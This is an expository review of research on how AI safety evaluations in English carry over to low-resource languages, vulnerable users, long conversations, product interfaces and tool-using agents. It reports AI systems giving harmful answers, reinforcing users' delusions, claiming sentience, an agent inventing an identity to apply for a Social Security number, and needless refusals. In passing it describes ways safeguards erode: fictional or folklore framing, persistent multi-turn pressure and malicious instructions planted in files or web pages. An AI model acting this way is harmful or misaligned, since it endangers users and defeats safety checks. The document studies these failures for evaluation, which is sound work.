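In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition. Suppose a model has a robustness of 1, and a prompt has a hardness of 0 and an α of 2.7, about the average in the study. The probability of a safe response in English is σ(2.7), or 94%. In a language with a general difficulty of 0.2, the probability falls to 90%. If the prompt also has a language gap (τ) of 0.5 in that language, close to the typical size in the data, it falls to 69%.

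The data alone can't separate a language's overall difficulty from the language gaps of individual prompts. For example, adding 0.5 to the difficulty of Swahili and subtracting 0.5 from every prompt's Swahili gap would leave all the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore picked the 40 prompts on which models behaved most similarly across languages, and assumed that these had almost no language gap. This usually worked in simulations, but it failed when half of all prompts had gaps in the same direction. Of the prompts it picked then, 60% had a gap, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random.

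The individual gaps also depend on using English as the reference. When the researchers used other languages instead, the lists of the 100 largest gaps shared only about 55 entries on average. The finding about English was more stable, as English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations whichever reference they used.

Many prompts were harder in the lowest-resource languages than in English, even after allowing for each language's general difficulty. The share was 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The gaps tended to be largest for prompts about physical crimes such as theft and smaller for prompts about discrimination. Models were also less consistent over the ten runs in low-resource languages, so a test that runs each prompt once is less reliable in those languages.

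The study also tested prediction directly, by hiding all the results for one language and forecasting them from the rest. The AUROC was 0.875, compared with 0.70 for a forecast that used only each model's average failure rate. So a model's robustness and a prompt's hardness together predict fairly well which responses will be unsafe in a new language. But the forecast used nine languages, not just English, and the study didn't compare it with a simple average for each prompt, which might have done nearly as well. A high AUROC also doesn't show that the forecast gets the overall failure rate right.

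### English scores as a way to choose a model

*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 in 12 languages. Its 45,000 entries include translations, translations adapted to local conventions, and material that native speakers had posted online. Each model gets a vulnerability score, where lower is better. Half of the score comes from a multiple-choice task in which the model picks out unsafe prompts, so the score isn't a failure rate. Some prompts exist in only one language, so one language's set may be harder than another's.

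Here are the scores of four models in four of the languages:

| Model | English | Thai | Hungarian | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.0 | 5.9 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 18.6 | 30.5 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.6 | 20.6 | 26.7 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 38.7 | 34.3 | 47.0 |

English was the safest language for four of the nine models and the least safe for none. Eight of the nine did better in English than on average in the other 11 languages, but results varied widely among those languages. On a scale where lower is safer, Claude's Hungarian score was twice its English score, and its Thai score was less than half. But Claude was also oversensitive in Thai, treating many harmless prompts as harmful, so the low score is only partly good news. A language's resource level was a poor guide to the scores. Ning and colleagues class Hungarian as medium-resource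 and Bengali as low-resource, but both Claude and GPT-4o did worse in Hungarian than in Bengali.

English scores were a better guide to which model to choose. Across the 36 possible pairs of the nine models, the model with the better English score also had the better Bengali score in 30 pairs and the better Hungarian score in 24, compared with 18 expected by chance. Claude had the best English score and came second in Bengali and third in Hungarian, not far behind the best. These scores are for old models, but they fit the argument that tests are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model will behave unsafely.

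### Smaller studies with African and Asian languages

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, machine-translated 75 harmful requests from English into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, gave no unsafe responses to the English requests and 35 to the 375 translations (9.3%). Rates ranged from 6.7% to 10.7% across the five languages, but each language had only five to eight unsafe responses, so these differences are too small to interpret. Of the 35 unsafe responses, 24 came from just 25 requests, which included some background text along with the harmful question.

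A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if all the responses were independent (p = 0.0013). They weren't quite independent, since the same 75 requests appear in every language, but grading is a bigger problem. A small Meta model labelled the responses, and no native speaker checked its labels. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of the safe responses in the five languages and none in English, that would account for about half of the 35. Gaikwad treats the rates as a lower bound because the prompts were not adapted to local usage, but false alarms would make the rates too high.

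The largest reported drop in refusals is in *LSR* (Faruna, 2026), a benchmark for four languages spoken in Nigeria. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. With only 14 prompts per language, the Igala result of five refusals is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 61%, so the order of the four languages could easily be due to chance.

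The English and Nigerian prompts also differ in framing. The English ones ask directly for something harmful, while the others present the request as history, fiction or folklore, often involving figures such as a local ruler or a traditional healer. People often use this kind of framing to get past a model's safeguards in English too. Faruna argues that language matters more than framing but doesn't publish separate results for the two. The benchmark counts refusals by searching for English phrases such as "cannot assist", so it can miss a refusal written in Hausa. Both problems make the drop look larger, and the study can't show how much of it would remain without them.

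Faruna defines the benchmark's summary measure as the proportion of English refusals lost in another language. For Igala this would be 0.61 (1 − 35 ÷ 90), but the published figure is 0.55, which is the difference between the English and Igala refusal rates.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, examined the models' internal workings instead of grading their answers. From an existing English set of harmful questions, they produced two versions in each of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For the literal version, native speakers corrected a machine translation. For the localised version, native speakers rewrote it to sound natural in the community while keeping the harmful intent. The study used small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), including versions of Llama, Mistral and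 Qwen.

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers. Oppong and colleagues averaged these lists for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result is a direction that separates harmful from harmless English prompts, and earlier research has linked such a direction to refusal. They then did the same for each African language and calculated how much of the English direction it retained:

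share retained = (English direction · other language's direction) ÷ (English direction · English direction),

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If harmful intent looked the same inside the model in both languages, the share would be 100%.

The share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and about 27% in the other, Llama in Swahili. Localising the prompts lowered the share by at most about 3 percentage points in 10 of the combinations and raised it slightly in the other two. Localisation therefore had much less effect than the change of language.

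The effect on users is less clear. The models' average calculated probability of beginning with a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or its local equivalent, was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. It was nearly 4% in Hausa, where models retained almost none of the English direction, and about 0.2% in the other three languages. The comparison is rough because the refusal phrases differ between languages, but it gives no sign that retaining more of the English direction leads to more refusals. A low probability of these phrases also doesn't show that the answers were harmful, because many were garbled and a model can refuse in other words.

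### Medical questions in Hausa, and the choice of model

These studies mainly concern harmful requests. A health service also needs correct answers to ordinary questions, and refusing those is usually a failure. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions in English and Hausa about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. Each disease had one question about treatment, one about an emergency, one that invited a harmful answer and one about a traditional remedy. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop taking the medicine. The standard treatment lasts six months, and stopping early can make the disease resistant to drugs.

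Five of the six models were small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and can run on an ordinary computer without an internet connection. Two of these had extra medical training. The sixth was a frontier model (one of the most capable available), which the researchers used through Google's Gemini service. Two fluent Hausa speakers without clinical qualifications independently scored the 128 responses against Nigerian national guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one. A wrong, missing or unintelligible answer scored 0.

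The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, and the frontier model averaged 2.00 and 1.75. Gabriel and colleagues attribute the low Hausa scores to the class of model, because the frontier model could answer in Hausa. But service errors removed most of the frontier model's responses. Of the 128 responses, 120 came from the small models, which leaves only four per language from the frontier model. The averages for each disease imply that all four were about tuberculosis, because the malaria and sickle cell averages match totals over 20 responses, the number from the five small models, and only the tuberculosis averages match totals over 24. The study therefore has no evidence about how the frontier model handles malaria or sickle cell disease in Hausa.

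The two groups can still be compared on tuberculosis alone:

| Average score on tuberculosis | English | Hausa | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 1.60 | 0.05 | −1.55 |
| Frontier model | 2.00 | 1.75 | −0.25 |

The frontier model was 0.40 points better than the cheaper offline model in English and 1.70 points better in Hausa, so the effect of switching to Hausa depends on the model. An organisation that compared the two in English might reasonably choose the cheaper model because the difference was modest and it works offline, but its Hausa-speaking users would then get much worse answers.

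Four answers from one frontier model are weak evidence for a general rule. "Small" also combines several factors, including the number of parameters, the developer's training data and the compression that lets a model run on a cheap computer. Results varied among the small models too. Google's Gemma 2 9B still averaged 0.67 in Hausa, while Qwen2.5 7B fell from 1.83 to −0.33. In LinguaSafe, the same Qwen model did better in Bengali and Malay than in English, so a good result in one low-resource language doesn't guarantee a good result in another. Medical training didn't help in Hausa, possibly because it was in English, although the researchers couldn't check this.

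An average near zero can also hide very different failures. One of the medical models, MedGemma 4B, timed out on most Hausa questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered a substantial minority of them in Swahili, which is unrelated to Hausa. Other answers were fluent but wrong, which is probably more dangerous because users can see that a blank reply is useless.

The share of harmful answers is less certain than the drop in correctness. In the original labels, the small models' share rose from 5% in English to 38% in Hausa, but the Hausa figure fell to 25% after the researchers resolved the raters' disagreements. Most of these were over garbled or evasive replies to emergencies, which only one rater called harmful. The raters agreed much more on correctness, and the second rater also found a large difference in Hausa, giving the small models an average correctness score of 0.18 and the frontier model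 2.00.

A more capable model may not be better at refusing harmful requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash is more capable than the models in the Hausa study, but it still had a low refusal rate in Hausa in Faruna's test. That test had problems, but they probably don't explain the whole drop. A model that knows Hausa well can give more useful answers to everyone, including people who ask for something harmful. Paying for a better model could therefore fix wrong medical advice without preventing misuse.

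### Why results differ between languages

The most common explanation is that developers do most of their safety training in English, just as researchers do most of their safety research in English. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Shen and others in which safety training improved models' behaviour more in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones. The small open models that Oppong and colleagues examined had no explicit safety training in African languages. This could explain why so little of the English direction appeared in those languages, but it also means the study can't show whether the cause was a lack of safety training in them or a failure of English training to carry over.

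A shortage of training data can't explain why Grok and DeepSeek did worst in English, the language with the most data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies may balance helpfulness and safety differently, but they have no tested explanation. When they read 300 pairs of responses from the configurations that did worst in English, they typically found a detailed harmful answer in English and a short refusal in the low-resource language.

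Weak comprehension complicates the picture, because it can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. Gaikwad started with 100 requests but dropped 25 about copyright. Llama would reproduce song lyrics in English but not in Yoruba, because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics. A grader would have recorded this inability as respect for copyright. With other grading rules, the same weakness counts as a failure:

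| Study | A long, garbled reply | A clear refusal in the user's language |
|---|---|---|
| Faruna | Failure, because it has no English refusal phrase | Failure, unless it is very short |
| Zhang and colleagues | Left out as invalid | Safe |
| Gabriel and colleagues | Wrong, and harmful in an emergency | Wrong, and harmful in an emergency |

The last row differs partly because the Hausa study used legitimate medical questions, which a model should answer. The table also shows why failure rates from different studies can't be compared directly, even for the same language.

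Weak comprehension probably matters most for small models. In the study by Oppong and colleagues, native speakers who read the outputs found repeated prompts, stray Bible verses in Twi, switches into other languages and corrupted Amharic script. But weak comprehension can't explain every failure, because they also found that Mistral had helped with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

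Poor translation is another possible cause. In MultiJail, a question about stealing a car became a Bengali question about warming up a car, and a question about selling drugs became one about selling medicine. A model that answers the harmless Bengali question seems to fail if the grader judges its reply against the original English. Native speakers rated 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations and found noticeable problems in 11%. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in language gaps, but bad translations caused some of the largest gaps. Other test sets may have worse problems. Ning and colleagues found errors in 71% of their plain machine translations into Bengali and 36% of those into Malay before revising them.

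Some harms depend on local law, medicine or custom, and translating an English test won't reveal them. For example, Nigerian guidelines prohibit chloroquine for the most dangerous form of malaria, so a test for a Nigerian health service should check whether the model recommends it. An English list of harmful requests written for American users is unlikely to mention it. Translated tests can also contain material that doesn't fit the local culture. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers about 30 well-translated prompts with very large gaps between languages and found a cultural mismatch in 12. Some referred to American institutions, such as the Social Security number, that mean little to a Bengali speaker.

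Localising the wording of test questions doesn't necessarily reveal harms that the English tests omit. Oppong and colleagues rewrote English questions to sound natural in Hausa or Twi, but the underlying harms still came mainly from an English list. Their finding that localisation made little difference therefore doesn't extend to harms missing from that list. Gaikwad argues that automated attacks can't find such harms either, because they only search the categories that people have given them. Gaikwad compares the problem with pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated these devices mostly on light-skinned people, and a 2020 study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. The argument about automated attacks is plausible, but Gaikwad's experiment doesn't test it, because it used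 translations of a standard English list.

### When an English result is informative

English results are most useful for comparing models that are all fluent in the users' language, on harms that are much the same everywhere. They can also help testers choose which prompts to try first, since a prompt that many models fail in English is likely to be hard in other languages too. They are a poor basis for estimating the failure rate in another language. A deployer can't multiply an English rate by a standard factor to get the rate in Hausa, for example, because the error can go in either direction. Grok's English failure rate would have overstated its Bengali rate by a factor of 1.8. For Llama 3.1 8B, zero failures in 75 English prompts would have suggested a true rate of no more than about 4%, less than half of the 9.3% that Gaikwad measured in the other languages.

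A good safety result in English is almost no evidence that a small offline model will be safe in a low-resource language. The five models in the Hausa study would have passed a check in English. An English test that measures only refusals is also no evidence of how accurate any model's ordinary advice is.

A bad English result deserves more weight than a good one. Even in Bengali, its safest language, Grok failed on 12.3% of the attack prompts, about twice the highest overall rate of any OpenAI model in the study. Rejecting a model for poor English results will occasionally be a mistake. In LinguaSafe, for example, Qwen2.5 7B ranked sixth of nine in English but first in Bengali. But a deployer who makes that mistake loses one candidate, whereas accepting a model on its English results alone could expose every Hausa-speaking user to unmeasured failures.

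## How users and product settings change the result

The failure rate a developer measures may not hold for a particular service, because the rate depends on the language, who the users are, how they talk to the model and what the product allows the model to do. A deployer can sometimes correct for these differences by reweighting, which means putting its own traffic shares into the segment formula, but only if someone has already measured the failure rate for each segment.

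### Who is asking

A user asks a chatbot how to lose weight without going to a gym, and it suggests eating a little less, walking more and weighing themselves once or twice a week. This is sensible for most people, but it could cause a relapse in a 17-year-old who has only just regained a healthy weight after anorexia. The case comes from Kempermann and colleagues, whose grader scored the same advice lower when told that the user was vulnerable. The chatbot suggested that people with a history of disordered eating see a professional, but only at the end, after detailed instructions for cutting calories.

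The researchers put 48 questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model had written the questions from Reddit posts asking for advice. American professionals in healthcare and finance then invented people with low, medium or high vulnerability who might ask them. The highly vulnerable people had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. The table shows the average scores for health advice, where 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe.

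| Model | Generic user | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |

For advice about money, the scores were 1.8 to 1.9 points lower for highly vulnerable users than for a generic one. The three models came in the same order in every group, so a test that ignores the user could still help a deployer choose between them. (The grader was OpenAI's o3, which might favour GPT-5.)

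The fall is probably exaggerated. Kempermann and colleagues told the grader that it could score highly vulnerable users one point lower than the scoring rules suggested, and the least vulnerable users one point higher. If the grader always did this, the adjustment would account for about half of the fall for highly vulnerable users and all of the rise for the least vulnerable.

Describing their circumstances only partly solved the problem for highly vulnerable users. The researchers added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. They asked regular users of language models which facts they would mention, and professionals which facts mattered most. On health topics, the two groups' lists of five had 4.5 facts in common on average, so users seem to know what is relevant. Adding five facts raised the scores for highly vulnerable users from about 3 to almost 4, still about a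 point below the score from a grader that didn't know the user. People may also reveal less in a real conversation than they said they would.

A deployer may be able to correct for part of this difference without collecting new responses, because the model's responses stay the same and only their grades change. If the developer shares its test responses, the deployer can regrade them with its own users in mind and reweight the results. For a health service where 10% of users have low vulnerability, 30% medium and 60% high, GPT-5's average would be 3.7 instead of 5.1. The deployer can't make this correction if the developer publishes only the score for a generic user. But if users describe their circumstances, the model's answers will change, so the deployer needs new responses as well as new grades.

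### Why correct models had misinformed users

Even a model that can give the right answer may not help its users find it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

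Participants read up to two scenarios each, chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
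|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| A model playing the patient and using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People using a model chose the right level of care no more often than the control group. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

Information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they received the whole scenario, but a relevant condition came up in only about 69% of their conversations with people. Bean and colleagues read 30 of these conversations and found 16 in which the user's first message left out important information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. A doctor would have asked about them, because patients often don't know which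 symptoms matter.

Users also had trouble recognising a correct suggestion. When a conversation included a relevant condition, at most about half of users then named one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were correct, so users did only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. Hospitals had a similar problem with sepsis alerts, which did not help when nobody saw them in time.

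Fixing only one of these problems would not have been enough. If the models had named a relevant condition in 95% of the conversations but users had still kept it only half the time, about 48% of the answers would have been right, which is about how well the control group did without a model.

The models themselves caused some of the failures. Two users described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

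Tests without real users did not predict these results. The researchers gave the models 236 questions from medical licensing exams about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario. The researchers also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never, whereas real people varied much more. The rate at which simulated patients named a relevant condition was unrelated to the rate among real people. This is a reason for caution about the long conversations in system cards, where a model usually plays the user too.

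The models date from 2024, and the participants were only imagining their symptoms. A newer model's questions might be better, and a person in pain might describe the problem more or less carefully. But more recent evidence suggests the way people describe symptoms still matters. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test by Ramaswamy and others of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. In more than half of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health's advice was to see someone within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. When friends or relatives in the scenario played down the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care.

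Reweighting can't correct for any of this. If the model always receives every symptom in a test, the results include no cases of users leaving some out that could be given more weight, and a test of the model's answers doesn't measure what people will do with them. A deployer needs new data from people like its own users, covering both what the model tells them and what they decide.

### Long conversations

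OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer a suicidal user to a hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

OpenAI has since reported progress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company's latest models at that time stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen because they were likely to cause failures. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

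OpenAI doesn't give the rates before or after the second improvement. If 50% means that the share of safe responses rose by half, that share was at most 67% beforehand. The earlier figure of 95% probably comes from a different test, so the two don't conflict, but the difference shows how much the choice of test conversations matters. Some of the protection may be specific to ChatGPT, such as its safety summaries, which are short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next.

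Outside researchers have measured larger declines, though mostly with smaller models. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models on two harmful requests, one about medical treatment and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a persistent user. The share of safe responses fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% by the sixth and 15–44% by the 51st, depending on the model and the request.

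About 70% of the total decline had happened by the sixth reply, so even a fairly short conversation would have revealed most of it. The simulated user's messages became milder while the model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's earlier concessions make later ones more likely. However, mild wording can still hide a harmful aim, and the study relies on one automated grader. It also uses only two requests and a simulated user who never gives up, so its results are not failure rates for ordinary long conversations.

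The same pattern appears in medical tests with far fewer turns. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese benchmark, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 5.5 over three turns. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 three-turn conversations in which the user intends to treat themselves. The share of unsafe responses rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. At least one response was unsafe in 71.6% of the conversations. A deployer who knew only the first-turn rate and assumed the three responses were independent would have expected 60%.

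First-turn results can also make the less safe model look safer. In *TAF-MED*, one model gave fewer unsafe first responses than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% compared with 33.8%). But when its first response was safe, a later one was unsafe 96.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Overall, about 97% of its conversations included an unsafe response, compared with about 81% of GPT-5.4 Mini's.

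Safeguards can also fail when the user puts no pressure on the model. *TherapyProbe* (2026) tested three mental health chatbots that had passed benchmarks in which the user states a crisis directly. All three failed to respond properly when a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns.

If a developer published failure rates for each stage of a conversation, a deployer could reweight them by the length of its own conversations. But people who talk to a chatbot for hours may differ from those who leave after one question. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the conversations of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Declarations of romantic interest and messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. The researchers can't tell whether length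 led to these messages or the messages kept people talking. Reweighting by length would be reliable only if the test conversations had become long for the same reasons as the real ones, which is unlikely when a tester fixes the number of turns.

### The product around the model

Researchers usually test models through the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate, but most people talk to a model through a website or an app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of access for GPT-4o and GPT-5. Kimi K2, an open model, played a user with delusional, conspiratorial or pseudoscientific ideas in 20-turn conversations. Research assistants graded the responses for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside help.

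GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the ChatGPT website, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website, though the difference was smaller. A deployer therefore can't assume the finished product is always safer than the API, or apply a standard correction for the difference.

GPT-5 also looked safer than GPT-4o through the API, but the API results exaggerated its advantage. GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5 on the website, while the API results imply roughly six times as much or more. These ratios are imprecise because there were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface. The experiment also can't show which part of the product caused the difference between the website and the API. The website may have had a different system prompt or extra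 filters, and Kirgis and colleagues had to assume that the underlying model was the same. When they repeated a test through the same API two months later, the behaviour had completely reversed.

System prompts alone can change a ranking, as Anthropic's political test of Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 showed. The effect of giving a model access to documents is less clear. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, Command R+ could search the internet, but its users were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. Command R+ differed from the other two models in many other ways, so the study doesn't show whether the search helped or hurt.

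Some products also use a scaffold, which is software that organises a task into steps and calls a model to carry them out. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models directly and with three scaffolds. The tests covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the refusal of harmless requests. Two scaffolds lowered the average score by only 0.8 percentage points each. The third, which splits a question into parts and sends them to separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points.

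Individual models' scores changed much more than the averages did. On the sycophancy questions, the third scaffold lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points but raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. Someone who had tested only one of these models might have concluded that the scaffold was dangerous or that it was a good safeguard, depending on which one they tested. Opus 4.6 helped build the software for the experiment, so Gringras calls for an independent team to repeat the experiment with software built using a different model.

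Much of the effect seems to come from the form of the question. Many of the test questions were multiple-choice, and the third scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. In a separate experiment without that scaffold, changing from multiple-choice to open questions moved most scores by about 5 to 20 points. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the change doesn't mean that the models became more or less safe. But chatbot users rarely offer a list of possible answers, so a deployer should be wary of a safety score from multiple-choice questions.

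A deployer can't reweight API results to calculate its own product's effect, because it doesn't know how its system prompt, documents and filters will change each response. It can reuse the developer's prompts if it can get them, but it has to run them through its own product and grade the new responses.

### Agents that use tools

A user can decide whether to follow a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent can transfer money or publish a password itself. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how eight countries and the European Commission jointly tested this kind of risk as part of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

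The testers gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information, and the models acted as agents with simulated tools that could do no real damage. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless but the agent came across a malicious instruction in a file or on a web page. Some tasks were harmless requests that a careless agent could mishandle, such as posting a set of tweets, one of which contained a password.

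Human evaluators gave the larger model an average pass rate of about 46%, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller model averaged about 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. In the network's previous exercise, which used ordinary conversations, pass rates reached about 99%, and even the worst category had a higher pass rate than any in the agent tests. This suggests that agents are harder to make safe, but the comparison can't show how much harder because the two exercises used different models and tasks.

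The agent passed 46% of the tasks, but the 54% it failed include some in which it did nothing harmful. The evaluators also counted it as a failure if an agent refused a harmless request or couldn't use the tools, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed because the agent couldn't carry them out. A more capable agent would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it might also complete more of the harmful requests. A deployer should therefore ask for separate rates for harmful actions, needless refusals and technical failures.

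The larger model was safer in English than in the other languages overall, but the smaller one was not. Each model attempted each task only once per language. With 156 tasks, the 95% interval around a pass rate of 46% is about ±8 percentage points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

Of the two model graders used in these tests, one disagreed with the human evaluators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The graders were usually too lenient, although both were stricter than the human evaluators in Mandarin. In some tasks, an agent began to carry out a harmful request and then stopped to ask the user a question. The human evaluators counted this as a failure because the agent had already done part of the harm, but a model grader sometimes passed it.

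Agents also sometimes treated the tasks as simulations. One made up an identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while warning that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Seah and colleagues attribute much of this behaviour to unrealistic tools, but found that the tools didn't seem to be the cause in some cases, including this one.

Reweighting is useful for agents when a developer reports separate results for settings like the deployer's, as Anthropic did for Haiku 5.5. It can't account for a tool or permission that was missing from the test. A deployer that gives an agent access to its own customer records therefore needs new data. It can collect this data without risk to the real records by simulating the agent's tools, as OpenAI did for its programming agent.

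Long tasks also need their own tests. Each extra step gives an agent another chance to do something harmful, as each extra response does in a conversation, and early mistakes can affect later steps. A test of short tasks can't show whether the agent would recover from those mistakes or make them worse.

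## Building a safety test in another language

A deployer that needs new responses in its users' language has to find prompts in that language, rules for grading the responses, and people who can apply those rules. The network of governments behind the agent exercise had earlier tried to do this in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* and are unusually open about what went wrong.

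Teams from Singapore, Japan, Canada, Kenya and elsewhere tested two open-weight models (which anyone can download), Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts from existing test sets. A full set had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaks, such as attempts to make the model reveal a password, 148 prompts about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. A third model graded the responses, and native speakers checked its grades. The teams ran the tests before February 2025 and first published the report that June, with a later version in January 2026, so their experience with the method is now more useful than the models' scores.

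### The language variety and the jurisdiction

Building a test requires more detail than the name of a language. Cantonese has no standard written form, so the Canadian team chose Hong Kong's dialect in traditional characters. It translated its Farsi prompts into formal Farsi, but later noted that people may chat with a model in informal Farsi, which is substantially different. A deployer should write down which script and level of formality its users prefer, and how much they mix in other languages.

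A team building a safety test in another language also has to choose a jurisdiction. The team behind the Cantonese prompts judged responses by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, rather than those of Hong Kong. This made some prompts invalid, including one that treated T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* as under copyright. The copyright in Eliot's works expired in Canada on 1 January 2016, 50 years after his death, so a model that supplies the poem there does nothing wrong. Graders who followed the original English rules would have failed a model for supplying the poem and passed it for refusing. In Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, the same prompt remains valid until the end of 2035.

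The Hausa health service faces the same choice, because Hausa speakers in Nigeria and Niger live under different drug laws and health guidelines. If it serves both countries, it needs two sets of grading rules, even if it can use most of the same prompts.

A prompt in one language may also get a response in another. One of the two models answered the Cantonese prompts entirely in English 50% of the time and entirely in Mandarin 42%. The other answered in Mandarin 43% of the time and in a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin 42%. These results show how the models respond to Cantonese prompts, but they provide very little evidence of how safely the models write Cantonese. The Malay team suggested ending each prompt with a request to answer in Malay. A deployer should do this only if its product gives the model the same instruction, since otherwise the test would miss a problem that users will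 encounter.

### Translated, localised and native prompts

The easiest way to get prompts is to translate an English set by machine and have native speakers correct it. Even this can take a lot of work. The machine translations into Cantonese needed heavy editing because the software kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin.

Small translation errors can change what a prompt tests. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used the neutral word for "copy". Another prompt asked the model to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish, but the translator changed "Hello" to the Malay "Helo". The model refused because "Helo" isn't an English word, and a grader could easily mistake the refusal for caution.

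Measuring the quality of the translations before running the test is therefore worthwhile. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, reviewers checked 720 translated prompts in 12 languages and replaced 28 whose meaning or cultural setting had shifted. The share replaced ranged from 1 in 60 for Gujarati to 5 in 60 for Tamil. When reviewers could not translate a prompt into a language, they dropped it from that language's set. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) combined automatic quality scores with native speakers' ratings of 50 prompts per language. It also repeated the grading on back-translated text, which hardly changed the average result but did change individual scores (the correlation was about 0.8).

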